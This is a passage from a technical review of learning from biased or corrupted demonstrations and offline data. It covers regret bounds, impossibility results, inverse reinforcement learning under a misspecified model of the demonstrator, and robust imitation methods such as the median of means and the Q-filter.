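The minimum can't exceed the value at w = 0. If 0 is among the candidates, the average regret is therefore at most ε plus a term of order √(ln(T|Π||Λ|/δ)/(Tε)), whatever the demonstrations contain. This corollary is the safety guarantee. It has the same form as the bound for a learner that ignores the demonstrations, except for the number of candidate weights inside the logarithm. Going from two candidates to eight raises the third term of the full bound by less than 5% at T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. With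 ε of about T^(−1/3), total regret grows as T^(2/3), so the average regret goes to zero. (The paper prints this exponent as −2/3, which would not give the stated rate.)

The guarantee concerns growth rates and is of little use for short runs. With two actions, eight candidates, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the third term alone is about 5.8, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1 per round. The theorem also assumes that the learner's action does not affect the next case. In a task where random actions rarely earn a reward, all candidate weights would have the same score until the first success. Robot-learning systems for such tasks often use gates with a learned value function instead.

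### Tests on 524 data sets

The bound guarantees little about short runs, so the experiments matter more here than experiments accompanying a theorem usually do. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues turned 524 classification data sets into bandit problems. Each class is an action, with a loss of 0 for the right class and 1 for any other, and the learner finds out only whether its own choice was right. They used between 0.5% and 4% of each data set as fully labelled demonstrations, and between 11.5% and 92% as rounds of practice.

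The experimenters corrupted the demonstrations in three ways. They replaced labels with random ones, shifted them to the next class in the list, or replaced them with the most common class, as a lazy annotator might. They applied each kind to 25%, 50% or 100% of the labels, which makes ten conditions including the clean one. The baselines included a learner that used only the demonstrations, one that used only its own feedback, and one that treated both sources as equally good bandit data. The experimenters tested ARRoW-CB with eight candidate weights and also with only two, 0 and 1.

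Across all ten conditions, the version with eight weights did best. On clean demonstrations, the learner that only copied them and never explored came first, and ARRoW-CB came second. When the experimenters shifted every label to the next class, the learner that ignored the demonstrations came first, and ARRoW-CB was slightly behind because it had to discover that the demonstrations were useless. Raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 narrowed that gap. With a quarter of the labels shifted, ARRoW-CB beat every competitor, so demonstrations with consistent errors were still worth using at a suitable weight.

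Eight candidates do better than two, so choosing only between full trust and none gives up some performance. Most of the eight are numerically close to full trust because a full label reveals the cost of every action, while a practice round reveals the cost of only one and requires the correction for rare actions. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues therefore count one demonstration as K/ε practice rounds when the two sources agree, or 160 rounds for two actions and ε = 0.0125. In that case, five of the eight candidate values of w are above 0.99, and the others are about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.

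Two details make the results weaker evidence for real use. For every algorithm and condition, the experimenters picked the learning rate that gave the lowest cost in the run they reported, which nobody can do in advance. This favours all the algorithms, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their level of performance. The experimenters also let ARRoW-CB act on its latest policy, whereas the theorem covers an average over all past policies.

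### Two worlds with the same recordings

*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) proves that the benefit ARRoW-CB seems to offer, gaining from good demonstrations at almost no risk, is impossible against a stronger competitor. In the paper's setting, the recordings contain rewards for each arm, and the average rewards in the recordings may differ from the real ones. The competitor is an optimistic learner that ignores the recordings and has regret of order ln T divided by the gap between the arms. No learner can do better than this when the recordings are accurate without doing worse in some cases when they are not.

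The proof compares two worlds, illustrated here with made-up numbers rather than the paper's values. Both last a million rounds, and every reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. In World 1, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0 and arm 2 has a mean reward of −0.05, and the recordings accurately reflect this. In World 2, the recordings and arm 1 are the same, but arm 2 has a mean reward of +0.05, which makes it the better arm.

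A well-tuned optimistic learner without recordings plays the worse arm about 11,000 times and loses roughly 550 in either world. A learner that uses the recordings so effectively that it plays arm 2 only 50 times on average in World 1 loses just 2.5 there. It can tell the worlds apart only by playing arm 2, because everything else is identical. The means of arm 2 in the two worlds differ by 0.1, so each play gives 0.1²/2 = 0.005 units of information (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence), and 50 plays give 0.25. By a standard inequality, the learner then has at least a 38.9% chance of playing arm 2 in no more than half of the rounds in World 2. Its expected loss there is therefore at least 9,700, compared with roughly 550 for the learner without recordings.

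In the general theorem, the gap in World 1 is T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½. Any learner whose regret in World 1 is lower than the optimistic learner's by a factor of some power of T must have regret of at least order T^(1−b) in a suitable World 2, which is always more than √T.

The number of recordings makes no difference. Even with infinitely many, the learner would only know the exact recorded averages, which are the same in both worlds. It can learn how these relate to the real averages only through real plays, but it benefits from the recordings by making fewer real plays.

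### Why both results hold

ARRoW-CB is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee allows a much larger loss. It is never much worse than a slow method that ignores the demonstrations, whereas the theorem rules out always being as good as a fast one. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. A learner that loses 9,700 in World 2 has an average regret of less than 1% per round, which is compatible with an average that goes to zero, but it still loses many times the 550 that the optimistic learner loses.

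Cheung and Lyu show that for plain bandits, where the learner has no information about the case at hand, the bound for ARRoW-CB is no better than the bound for explore-then-commit. This simple method tries every arm a fixed number of times, then sticks to the apparent best, and uses no recordings. The bound for ARRoW-CB improves on earlier ones only in the contextual setting with many possible policies, where good demonstrations can narrow down the policies faster than practice does.

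How much this difference matters depends on the task. For a website that shows a slightly worse article in 1% of visits, it may not matter whether regret grows as T^(2/3) or logarithmically. But if a robot breaks a cup with every mistake, 9,700 broken cups is much worse than 550.

### What a limit on the bias buys

The theorem leaves a way out for a learner that has reliable outside information. Cheung and Lyu give it a number V for each arm and assume that the recorded average for that arm is off by no more than V. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, then computes two optimistic estimates of each arm's reward:

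- the average of the learner's own trials, plus a bonus for having few of them;
- the average of the trials and recordings together, plus a smaller bonus, plus V times the share of recordings in the pooled data.

The learner takes the lower of the two estimates for each arm and plays the arm where that estimate is highest. If V is correct, both estimates are very likely to be above the arm's true average reward, so the lower one is also a safe upper limit.

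Suppose an arm has 100 trials averaging 0.50 and 10,000 recordings averaging 0.45. At a typical stage of a run, the estimate from the trials alone is about 1.13. With V = 0.1, the pooled estimate is about 0.61, and the recordings spare the learner many plays of a mediocre arm. With V = 0.7, the pooled estimate is about 1.21, so the learner uses the trials-only estimate and the recordings have no effect. The locked-in learner from the start of this section uses only a pooled estimate with V = 0. A correct V of at least D for arm 2 would have cancelled the false penalty in that arm's examples.

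Cheung and Lyu also work out how many plays the recordings save. Let ω be V plus the recorded average minus the true average. If an arm is worse than the best by some gap, each recording of it replaces a fraction (1 − ω/gap)² of a real play, up to constant factors, and nothing once ω reaches the gap. With a gap of 0.2 and accurate recordings, that fraction is 56% at V = 0.05, 25% at V = 0.1 and zero at V = 0.2. Even accurate recordings therefore save fewer plays when the learner is less sure of their accuracy. Recordings that make a bad arm look even worse save more plays than accurate ones. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no other consistent method could save much more with the same V.

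Simulations with four arms and 10,000 rounds were consistent with this. MIN-UCB did better than the learner without recordings when V was small and matched it when V was large. Two methods that always used the recordings had no such protection against a large V.

If V is too small, the guarantee no longer applies. Cheung and Lyu point out that their theorem rules out tuning V on the learner's own rewards if the aim is to beat a learner without recordings and never do worse. V has to come from elsewhere, such as cross-validation on earlier cases with both recorded and real outcomes. *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (Huang and Wu, 2024) derives limits on each arm's average reward from a diagram of what causes what. If operators used the handle mainly for wet cups and nobody recorded which cups were wet, the recordings would make the handle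 look worse than it is. The method finds the range of true averages that such a hidden cause allows, even when some recordings were left out of the data set. But the diagram must be correct, so the designer still needs knowledge that the recordings do not contain.

### Finding the best arm

Sometimes the final choice matters more than the rewards during learning, as it may in a clinical trial meant to find the best treatment with as few patients as possible. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) study this problem, requiring the learner to name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ. They again prove that no learner can both save trials when the recordings are good and avoid extra trials when they are bad.

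Their two worlds have different recordings, but using identical recordings makes the argument simpler and the result stronger. Suppose a learner must be right 95% of the time however misleading the recordings are. Any set of recordings could come from a world where arm 1 is best or from one where arm 2 is best. The learner can tell these worlds apart only through its own trials, so the minimum number of trials is the same as without recordings, even when the recordings are good.

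Given a valid V, Yang and colleagues' algorithm, LUCB-H, computes an upper and a lower limit for each arm, both with and without the recordings, and keeps the tighter ones. It stops once the leading arm's lower limit is above the upper limit of its closest rival. In simulations with five arms and 1,000 repetitions, LUCB-H needed far fewer trials than the version without recordings when the recordings were helpful, and about as many when they were misleading. When the recordings were misleading for only some arms, it saved trials on the others.

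However, the helpful recordings in these tests were unusually favourable. In one group, the true average reward was 0.8 for the best arm and 0.4 for the others, but the recorded averages were 0.9 and 0.2, which exaggerated the difference. The theorem guarantees a saving only if V plus the signed error is below a quarter of the true gap, or 0.1 here. For the weaker arms, V was 0.2 and the recorded average was 0.2 too low, so the sum was zero. Accurate recordings with the same V would give a sum of 0.2 and therefore no guaranteed saving.

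### The trade-off when no limit is known

A learner without a reliable V has to choose how much risk to take. Computer scientists study this choice as "algorithms with untrusted predictions". They call good performance with accurate advice "consistency" and protection against bad advice "robustness", and improving one often worsens the other.

*Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2025) works out the trade-off for a company that sets prices. In each round, the company sees a product's features, chooses a price and observes the demand. It also has old sales records from a market where customers may have reacted differently. Without the records, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order √T. A third impossibility result shows that no method can improve on this in the worst case without information about the bias in the records.

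If the company knows a limit V on the difference between the old and new demand parameters, its regret over T rounds is of order V²T plus a term that shrinks as the records become more varied, and never more than about √T. V is squared because revenue is nearly flat around the best price, so a small pricing error loses little revenue. The records are useful only if V is below about T^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million rounds, up to constants.

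When V is unknown, Zhang, Zhu and Xie propose testing the old records. The company spends about T^a rounds charging either the highest or the lowest price at random and estimates demand from the results. If this estimate is close enough to the one from the records, the company relies on the records for all remaining rounds. Otherwise, it discards them and learns from scratch. The exponent a must be below ½, and the records must be varied enough to give a precise estimate.

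The length of the test determines the trade-off between regret when the records are accurate and regret in the worst case. If the records are accurate, almost all the loss comes from the test, so regret is of order T^a. In the worst case, it is of order T^(1−a). The table gives both for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Strategy | Regret with accurate records | Regret in the worst case |
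|---|---|---|
| Test with a = 1/4 | 32 | 31,600 |
| Test with a = 1/3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Test with a = 2/5 | 250 | 4,000 |
| Ignore the records | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to about a million, so halving the regret when the records are accurate doubles the worst-case regret. The choice between rows depends on how likely the company thinks the records are to be accurate, because the mathematics doesn't determine which row is best.

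The most harmful bias is just small enough to pass the test, because the company then relies on slightly wrong records for the rest of the run. If the old market was completely different, the test detects the bias and the regret returns to about √T. Zhang, Zhu and Xie found the same pattern in a simulation with 5,000 rounds and ten levels of bias. The method did better than the learner without records at the lowest levels, did worst at an intermediate level and matched that learner at the highest. An adversary who knew the length of the test would choose the intermediate level.

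### Demonstrations that show only actions

Most of these theorems concern recordings that include rewards or costs, but many demonstrations show only what the demonstrator did. Cheung and Lyu's impossibility argument also applies to these demonstrations, although their paper does not treat this case. The proof uses nothing about the recordings except that they are equally likely in both worlds. A competent demonstrator in World 1 and a harmful one in World 2 can meet this condition, as in the earlier example with ten demonstrations of the wrong arm.

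A learner can avoid this only by assuming that World 2 is impossible or unlikely. Tang and colleagues do so by requiring the demonstrator to be right at least two-thirds of the time. Giving harmful demonstrators zero prior probability has the same effect. These assumptions about the demonstrator's competence replace V.

The safety guarantee of ARRoW-CB also holds when the expert only marks the lowest-cost action in each case. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues assign a cost of 0 to that action and 1 to all others. These invented costs can be badly wrong, since a slightly worse action gets the same cost as a much worse one. But they affect only the training of the candidate policies. The scores still come from real costs, and the candidate w = 0 does not use the demonstrations, so the corollary holds even if every marked action is wrong.

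MIN-UCB, LUCB-H and the pricing methods do not apply in their present form to demonstrations that record only actions. They combine recorded outcomes with new ones, and V limits the error in the learner's estimates from the recorded outcomes, which these demonstrations lack.

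## What can be guaranteed when the learner sees only demonstrations

A learner that receives no rewards of its own has w = 1 and cannot check the demonstrations against anything else. It might still infer what the demonstrator is trying to achieve and pursue that goal better than the demonstrator did. If only some of the demonstrations are bad, it might instead find the good ones and copy those. Both approaches require assumptions about the demonstrator that the learner cannot confirm from the demonstrations.

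### One behaviour, opposite goals

A learner that copies an operator who lifts every cup by the handle will drop as many cups as he does. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome. A learner that knew the operator wanted the cups upright could look for a better grasp.

To infer goals from actions, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward function acts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common: the person acts optimally, follows the softmax rule with some deliberateness β (known as Boltzmann rationality), or maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In all three, the person acts well apart from some randomness.

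*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). The table shows four descriptions of the operator who always uses the handle.

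| What he values | How he plans | What he does | Best grasp for his goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle 1, body 0 | Takes the best option | Handle | Handle |
| Handle −1, body 0 | Takes the worst option | Handle | Body |
| Both 0 | Uses the handle whatever the goal | Handle | Either |
| Handle 0.4, body 0.9 | Takes the option he wrongly believes is best | Handle | Body |

The first three rows follow constructions from the paper, and the last is the truth in this example. All four fit the recordings perfectly. More recordings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the policy exactly. New tasks would not help either, because every planner p has an opposite that treats each reward function as p would treat the negative of that function. Given the negative of p's reward function, the opposite planner behaves exactly as p does in every environment.

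A learner that doesn't know which row is true cannot guarantee a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. If one grasp is worth 1 and the other −1, the maximum loss per lift is 2. Choosing at random loses 1 on average, and always choosing the same grasp risks losing 2.

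When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one. An explanation whose planner ignores goals is also simple, because its program needs little beyond the policy itself, which every explanation has to reproduce. The true explanation is probably longer than this one, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Their other results require a "reasonable" programming language,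 because one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program.

The problem can arise even when the person is rational. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only one other hand can beat. She may want the money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites for this decision.

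### Assumptions that rule out some explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or planning that do not come from observation. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

Designers most often assume that the demonstrator is rational apart from noise. This excludes the opposite planner and the planner that ignores goals, but it also excludes the true explanation in the table, so the learner concludes that the operator values the handle. With a more detailed model of the demonstrator, the learner can infer specific errors, such as short-sighted planning, together with the goal, but the designer has to know which errors to include.

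Another option is to learn the demonstrator's planner from data, starting from a nearly rational planner or using tasks where the goal is known. Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Even with known goals, the learner must assume that the demonstrator makes the same errors in a new task.

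In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a learner that knew the demonstrator's kind of irrationality with one that always assumed a softmax with β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one grid task, a short-sighted demonstrator goes to the nearby reward because it cannot see the distant one. A learner that assumes a softmax infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

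### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

No model of a person is exactly right, so Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. In their setting, the reward depends on unknown parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and the true θ.

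The worst-case theorem shows that in tasks with continuous actions, the squared reward error can exceed half its maximum for some demonstrator, however small the model error. In the example, a person chooses a point between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether points near 0 or near 1 are worth more. The true θ is close to 0. The person follows the softmax rule, except that a tiny interval around 1 gets a billion times its normal weight. If the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers a θ close to 1.

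This is very unlikely in practice. With an interval 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is about 0.006, and the person would choose a point inside the interval only about once in 3,400 times. In the theorem, the point 1 counts as the most likely choice because it has the highest probability density, but a real data set would rarely consist of such choices. Hong and colleagues also consider this case unlikely.

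Their second theorem gives a bound for data that the person actually produces:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity and measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as θ changes. With unlimited data, the learner's best-fitting θ gives the data a higher average log-probability than the true θ does, by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. No model can give the data a higher average log-probability than the person's true action probabilities do, and the learner's model at the true θ gives a lower one by exactly the model error. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the model error, which gives the bound.

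The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model four times as accurate. The bound also depends heavily on c. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between two grasps, and θ is the difference in value between the grasps. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is 0.197, and a model error of 0.001 guarantees that θ is off by no more than 0.10. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the same model error only guarantees that θ is off by no more than 0.55. The guarantee is weaker because when someone already picks one grasp 99% of the time, a larger difference in value hardly changes their choices, which makes the size of the difference hard to infer.

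This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because a reversed planner is a large model error. If the model predicts the body grasp 99.3% of the time and the person uses the handle 99.3% of the time, the divergence is 4.9. The bound then allows every θ between −5 and 5.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Going up is therefore consistent with both low and high values of θ.

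They also bound the model error itself for two specific biases: wrong beliefs about what actions lead to, and undervaluing later rewards. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the bound for wrong beliefs is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs. An error of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 750, while even reversing a 99.3% preference gives a divergence of only 4.9.

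The experiments are therefore the better evidence that moderate biases do moderate harm. In three grid tasks, the simulated demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping in a wrong direction, or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the unknown θ was the pad's position, and the demonstrator either misjudged the engines or was still learning the game. In every case, reward errors were small when model errors were small.

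Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy, and the reward error fell as the model improved. But each step took the model directly towards the true policy, which researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour cannot count on. The reward in the grid and Lunar Lander tests also had only one unknown number.

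### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for a wrong model to be harmless. They count an inferred reward function as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A model passes if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function with the correct ranking. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of these changes:

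- multiplying all rewards by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward.

A learner can pass this test with a wrong value of β. If it assumes β is 1 when the true value is 10, it infers values that are ten times too large but in the right order. If the true value is −10 instead, a learner choosing between two grasps infers values with the wrong sign and prefers the worse grasp.

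Assuming the wrong discount factor can also make the learner rank two rewards in the wrong order. Suppose someone chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in 20 steps, and discounts by 10% per step. The later reward is worth about 0.36 to them now. A learner that assumes they discount by 2% per step explains the same choices with a later reward of about 0.55 instead of 3. It would then prefer the reward of 1 even if both were available immediately.

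In this framework, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the size of the error. They remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale both reward functions to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if the reward functions are exact opposites. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

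They also criticise the analysis by Hong and colleagues. Squared distance can be misleading because +0.001 and −0.001 are very close but favour opposite actions, while 1 and 1,000 are far apart but favour the same action. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and do not establish how often log-concavity holds.

The two groups mostly study different problems. Skalse and Abate allow very general reward functions and analyze the worst case, which suits a learner trying to discover what people want. The experiments by Hong and colleagues are closer to an engineering task where the designer knows everything about the goal except one number, such as where to land. The optimism of Hong and colleagues seems justified for such tasks, provided the demonstrator's bias is small.

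### Why the good demonstrations usually have to be the majority

Inferring goals is unnecessary if some of the demonstrations are good and the learner can tell which. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, propose a method that needs no labels, rewards or practice. They assume the demonstrator follows a good policy most of the time and occasionally switches to a worse one. The learner first clones all the data. It then retrains several times, each time weighting each recorded action by the probability that the previous policy gave it. In their experiments, the policy was an average of five networks and the method ran for five rounds.

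In a choice between two grasps, the first round is plain cloning, which gives each grasp a probability equal to its share of the recordings. Each later round multiplies the current probabilities by those shares and rescales them to sum to one, so after five rounds the odds are the original odds raised to the fifth power.

| Recordings that show the right grasp | Probability of the right grasp after five rounds |
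|---|---|
| 70% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 51% | 55% |
| 49% | 45% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 30% | 1.4% |

The method amplifies whichever grasp is most common in the demonstrations. If fewer than half of them use the grasp that works, the method does worse than plain cloning, and further rounds increase the damage. The formula doesn't include which grasp works, so swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" wouldn't change the calculation.

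When the bad demonstrations disagree with each other, the good ones don't need a majority. If 40% of recordings show the right grasp and six wrong grasps have 10% each, five rounds of Sasaki and Yamashina's method raise the right grasp's share to 99.4%. With continuous movements, however, even a good majority may not be enough. Sasaki and Yamashina note that the method can follow the wrong behaviour if it forms the main peak in the data, which can happen when a careful operator has one bad habit. If 70% of the movements are good but vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other 30% repeat one mistake with a standard deviation of 0.05, the peak of the bad movements is about 2.6 times as high as that of the good ones.

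Experiments on simulated robots followed this pattern. In one comparison, the demonstrator's mistakes were random, and scores were scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the good policy scored 1. The method averaged 0.75 over four robots, compared with 0.20 for a single cloned policy and 0.44 for an average of five cloned policies. Results were worse when the demonstrator's mistake was always the same action.

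The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the reward that a demonstrator earns despite making mistakes. Over 50 steps, a factor in this bound falls from 0.79 to 0.20 as the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, because the proof allows the reward to drop to zero after the first mistake. No theorem in the paper shows that the method recovers the good policy.

Other methods make different assumptions. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, prove that a learner can imitate robustly by training a classifier with a symmetric loss, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels always sum to a constant. Their method avoids strict assumptions about how the noise is distributed. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let a robot consider actions close to the demonstrated ones, which might correct for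 a person who overshoots the target but helps little if the right action is a completely different grasp.

### Contamination models and the median of means

Robust statistics offers guarantees against errors of any kind, as long as there are few enough of them. In Huber's classical contamination model, each data point comes from the genuine source with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary other source with probability ε. The corruption model of Liu and colleagues is harsher because an adversary chooses which fraction ε of the situation–action pairs to overwrite. If 5% of the pairs show red cups and ε is 5%, the adversary can overwrite all of those pairs, and no method can then learn how to handle red cups.

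Liu and colleagues base their method on the median of means. To estimate an average, a statistician divides the data into random batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the results. Suppose nine recordings of grip force, in newtons, fall into these batches:

- 9, 10 and 11, with a mean of 10;
- 10, 10 and 1,000, with a mean of 340;
- 9, 11 and 10, with a mean of 10.

The overall mean is 120, but the median of the batch means is 10, so the one altered value has no effect on the median. If someone also replaces a value in the last batch with 1,000, the median jumps to about 340. Two bad values out of nine, or 22%, are therefore enough to distort it.

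In general, more than half of the batches must be free of bad data. For large data sets and random batches of size b, the fraction of bad data, ε, must stay below the value at which (1 − ε)ᵇ = 1/2. That value is 20.6% for batches of three and 2.1% for batches of 33. Larger batches average out more ordinary noise but tolerate less corruption.

For imitation, Liu and colleagues replace the batch means with differences in loss. They compute how much worse a candidate policy π fits each batch than a rival π′ does, and take the median over the batches. They then choose the π whose strongest rival has the smallest median advantage. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice the learner repeatedly makes new batches, finds the one with the median difference, and updates both policies on that batch alone.

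Each batch holds at most 1/(3ε) pairs. Since a bad pair can spoil only one batch, at least two-thirds of the batches are clean. The theorem is stated for any ε below one half, but a batch must hold at least one pair, so the size limit can be met only when ε is at most 1/3.

With probability at least 1 − c₁δ, where c₁ is a constant, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the good one is of order

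log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, N is the number of pairs and τ is the final value of the objective. The first term matches the error of plain cloning on clean data and shrinks as the data set grows. But τ includes a part of order ε, which does not shrink. For the adversary who overwrites all the red cups, this has to be so.

The guarantee for reward is weaker still. It bounds the lost reward by a quantity of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ) / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and constants left out, the τ term alone exceeds the maximum possible loss unless τ is below 0.01%.

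Liu and colleagues suggest that a small final objective can certify the quality of the policy, but this holds only if the assumption about the share of bad data is true. If every recording shows the handle, all batches agree and a policy that always uses the handle fits them perfectly, so the objective is small.

In tests on simulated robots, the method did much better than the theory guarantees. With 60,000 pairs and up to 20% of them corrupted, it nearly matched the expert, while plain cloning failed. It also outperformed Sasaki and Yamashina's method. However, the experimenters chose the corrupted pairs at random and gave them random actions or random extreme values. These errors do not consistently favour one wrong action, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method handles systematic mistakes.

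Majority rules can also fail when the error rate depends on the situation. Sasaki and Yamashina expect this case to be more common in practice than a constant error rate, but leave it to future work. Suppose a data set has 900 correct recordings of plates and 100 recordings of cups, 80 of which wrongly show the cup being lifted by the handle. Bad recordings make up 8% of the data, far below half, but a learner that follows the majority in each situation will still lift cups by the handle.

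The median of means does not solve this. If each recording counts as one pair, the rule allows batches of four, and about 66% of such batches contain no cups. Two policies that differ only in how they lift cups therefore have a median difference of zero, and the method cannot choose between them. This would happen even if all 100 cup recordings were correct.

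## Experiments with degraded demonstrations in simulated tasks

A learner that sees only demonstrations usually has to follow whatever most of them show, but one that also receives rewards could in principle find one good demonstration among many bad ones. The main experiments that tested this in simulation, from 2017 to 2022, used fairly small neural networks trained to move simulated robots, cross grids or drive in video games. They are therefore historical evidence about rules for weighting demonstrations, and their results may not carry over to large pretrained models.

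ARRoW-CB picks one weight for all demonstrations. Most of the methods below assess each recorded step separately by comparing the demonstrated action with what the learner can already do.

### The Q-filter

Nair and colleagues call their reward gate the Q-filter. Their learner consists of two networks. The actor is the policy, which turns a situation into a movement. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. Each update has these steps:

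1. The learner draws 1,024 steps from its own experience and 128 from the demonstrations.
2. It trains the critic on all of them. The target for each step is the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's action in the next situation.
3. For every demonstrated step, it compares the critic's estimate for the demonstrated action with the estimate for the policy's own action in the same situation.
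4. If the demonstrated action has the higher estimate, the actor receives a cloning loss, the squared distance between the two movements. Otherwise the loss for that step is zero.
5. The actor also shifts towards movements with higher estimated value, whatever the demonstrations contain.

Suppose the critic correctly values the handle grasp at 0.4 and the body grasp at 0.9. While the policy still fails to grasp the object at all, imitating the handle demonstration helps it. Once the policy uses the body grasp, the filter stops it from imitating the handle grasp. The filter therefore lowers the demonstrations' influence without a fixed schedule.

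Nair and colleagues tested the method with 100 human demonstrations of stacking blocks in a simulator. When the learner was rewarded only for completing a stack of three, the full method succeeded in 99% of attempts, cloning alone in 1%, and learning from rewards alone in 0%. Removing the filter slowed learning on this task. On taller stacks, the filter gave mixed results, possibly because the learner was rewarded for each block and relied less on the demonstrations.

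These experiments did not lower demonstration quality in a controlled way, and the researchers discarded more than half of the stacking demonstrations beforehand because the operator knocked the tower over. The worst data came from a task in which the arm slides a puck to a target beyond its reach. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the learner needed about half as many steps as one without demonstrations. But the method also treats the place where the puck stopped as if it had been the target. When a puck stops 20 cm short, the learner can still learn how to reach that spot, so the 93 failures were useful too.

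Later papers found practical problems with the filter. According to *SCAPE* (2021), its on-off switching tends to make the gradients oscillate, which can keep the policy from converging. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) found that the filter gave worse results throughout than an imitation weight that fades smoothly. The paper suggests that the abrupt switching may be to blame, or that the critic's early errors weaken useful guidance. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance margin, so the learner still imitates actions that look slightly worse than its own. With a 10% margin and a policy action estimated at 0.9, it would imitate any demonstrated action estimated above 0.81. Small errors in the critic then matter less, but the learner also copies some actions that are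 in fact slightly worse.

### Weights based on recorded returns

If the recordings include rewards, the learner does not have to estimate how well the demonstrator did. Ning and Huang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervision from Noisy Demonstrations*, compute a weight for each recorded step from its return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that the demonstrator collected from that step to the end:

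weight = max(return − V(s), 0) / 10

V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total reward its own policy would collect from the same situation. The learner multiplies the imitation loss for the step by this weight and adds the result to its reinforcement-learning loss. At first V is low, so nearly every demonstration counts. As the learner improves, V rises and the poorer steps drop out of the imitation loss.

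A step's return measures everything that happened after the step. If an operator grasps a cup perfectly and then drops it over the shelf, the grasp has a return of zero and gets no weight. Ning and Huang rightly point out that poor recordings can contain useful steps, but their formula recovers those steps only if the rest of the recording went reasonably well.

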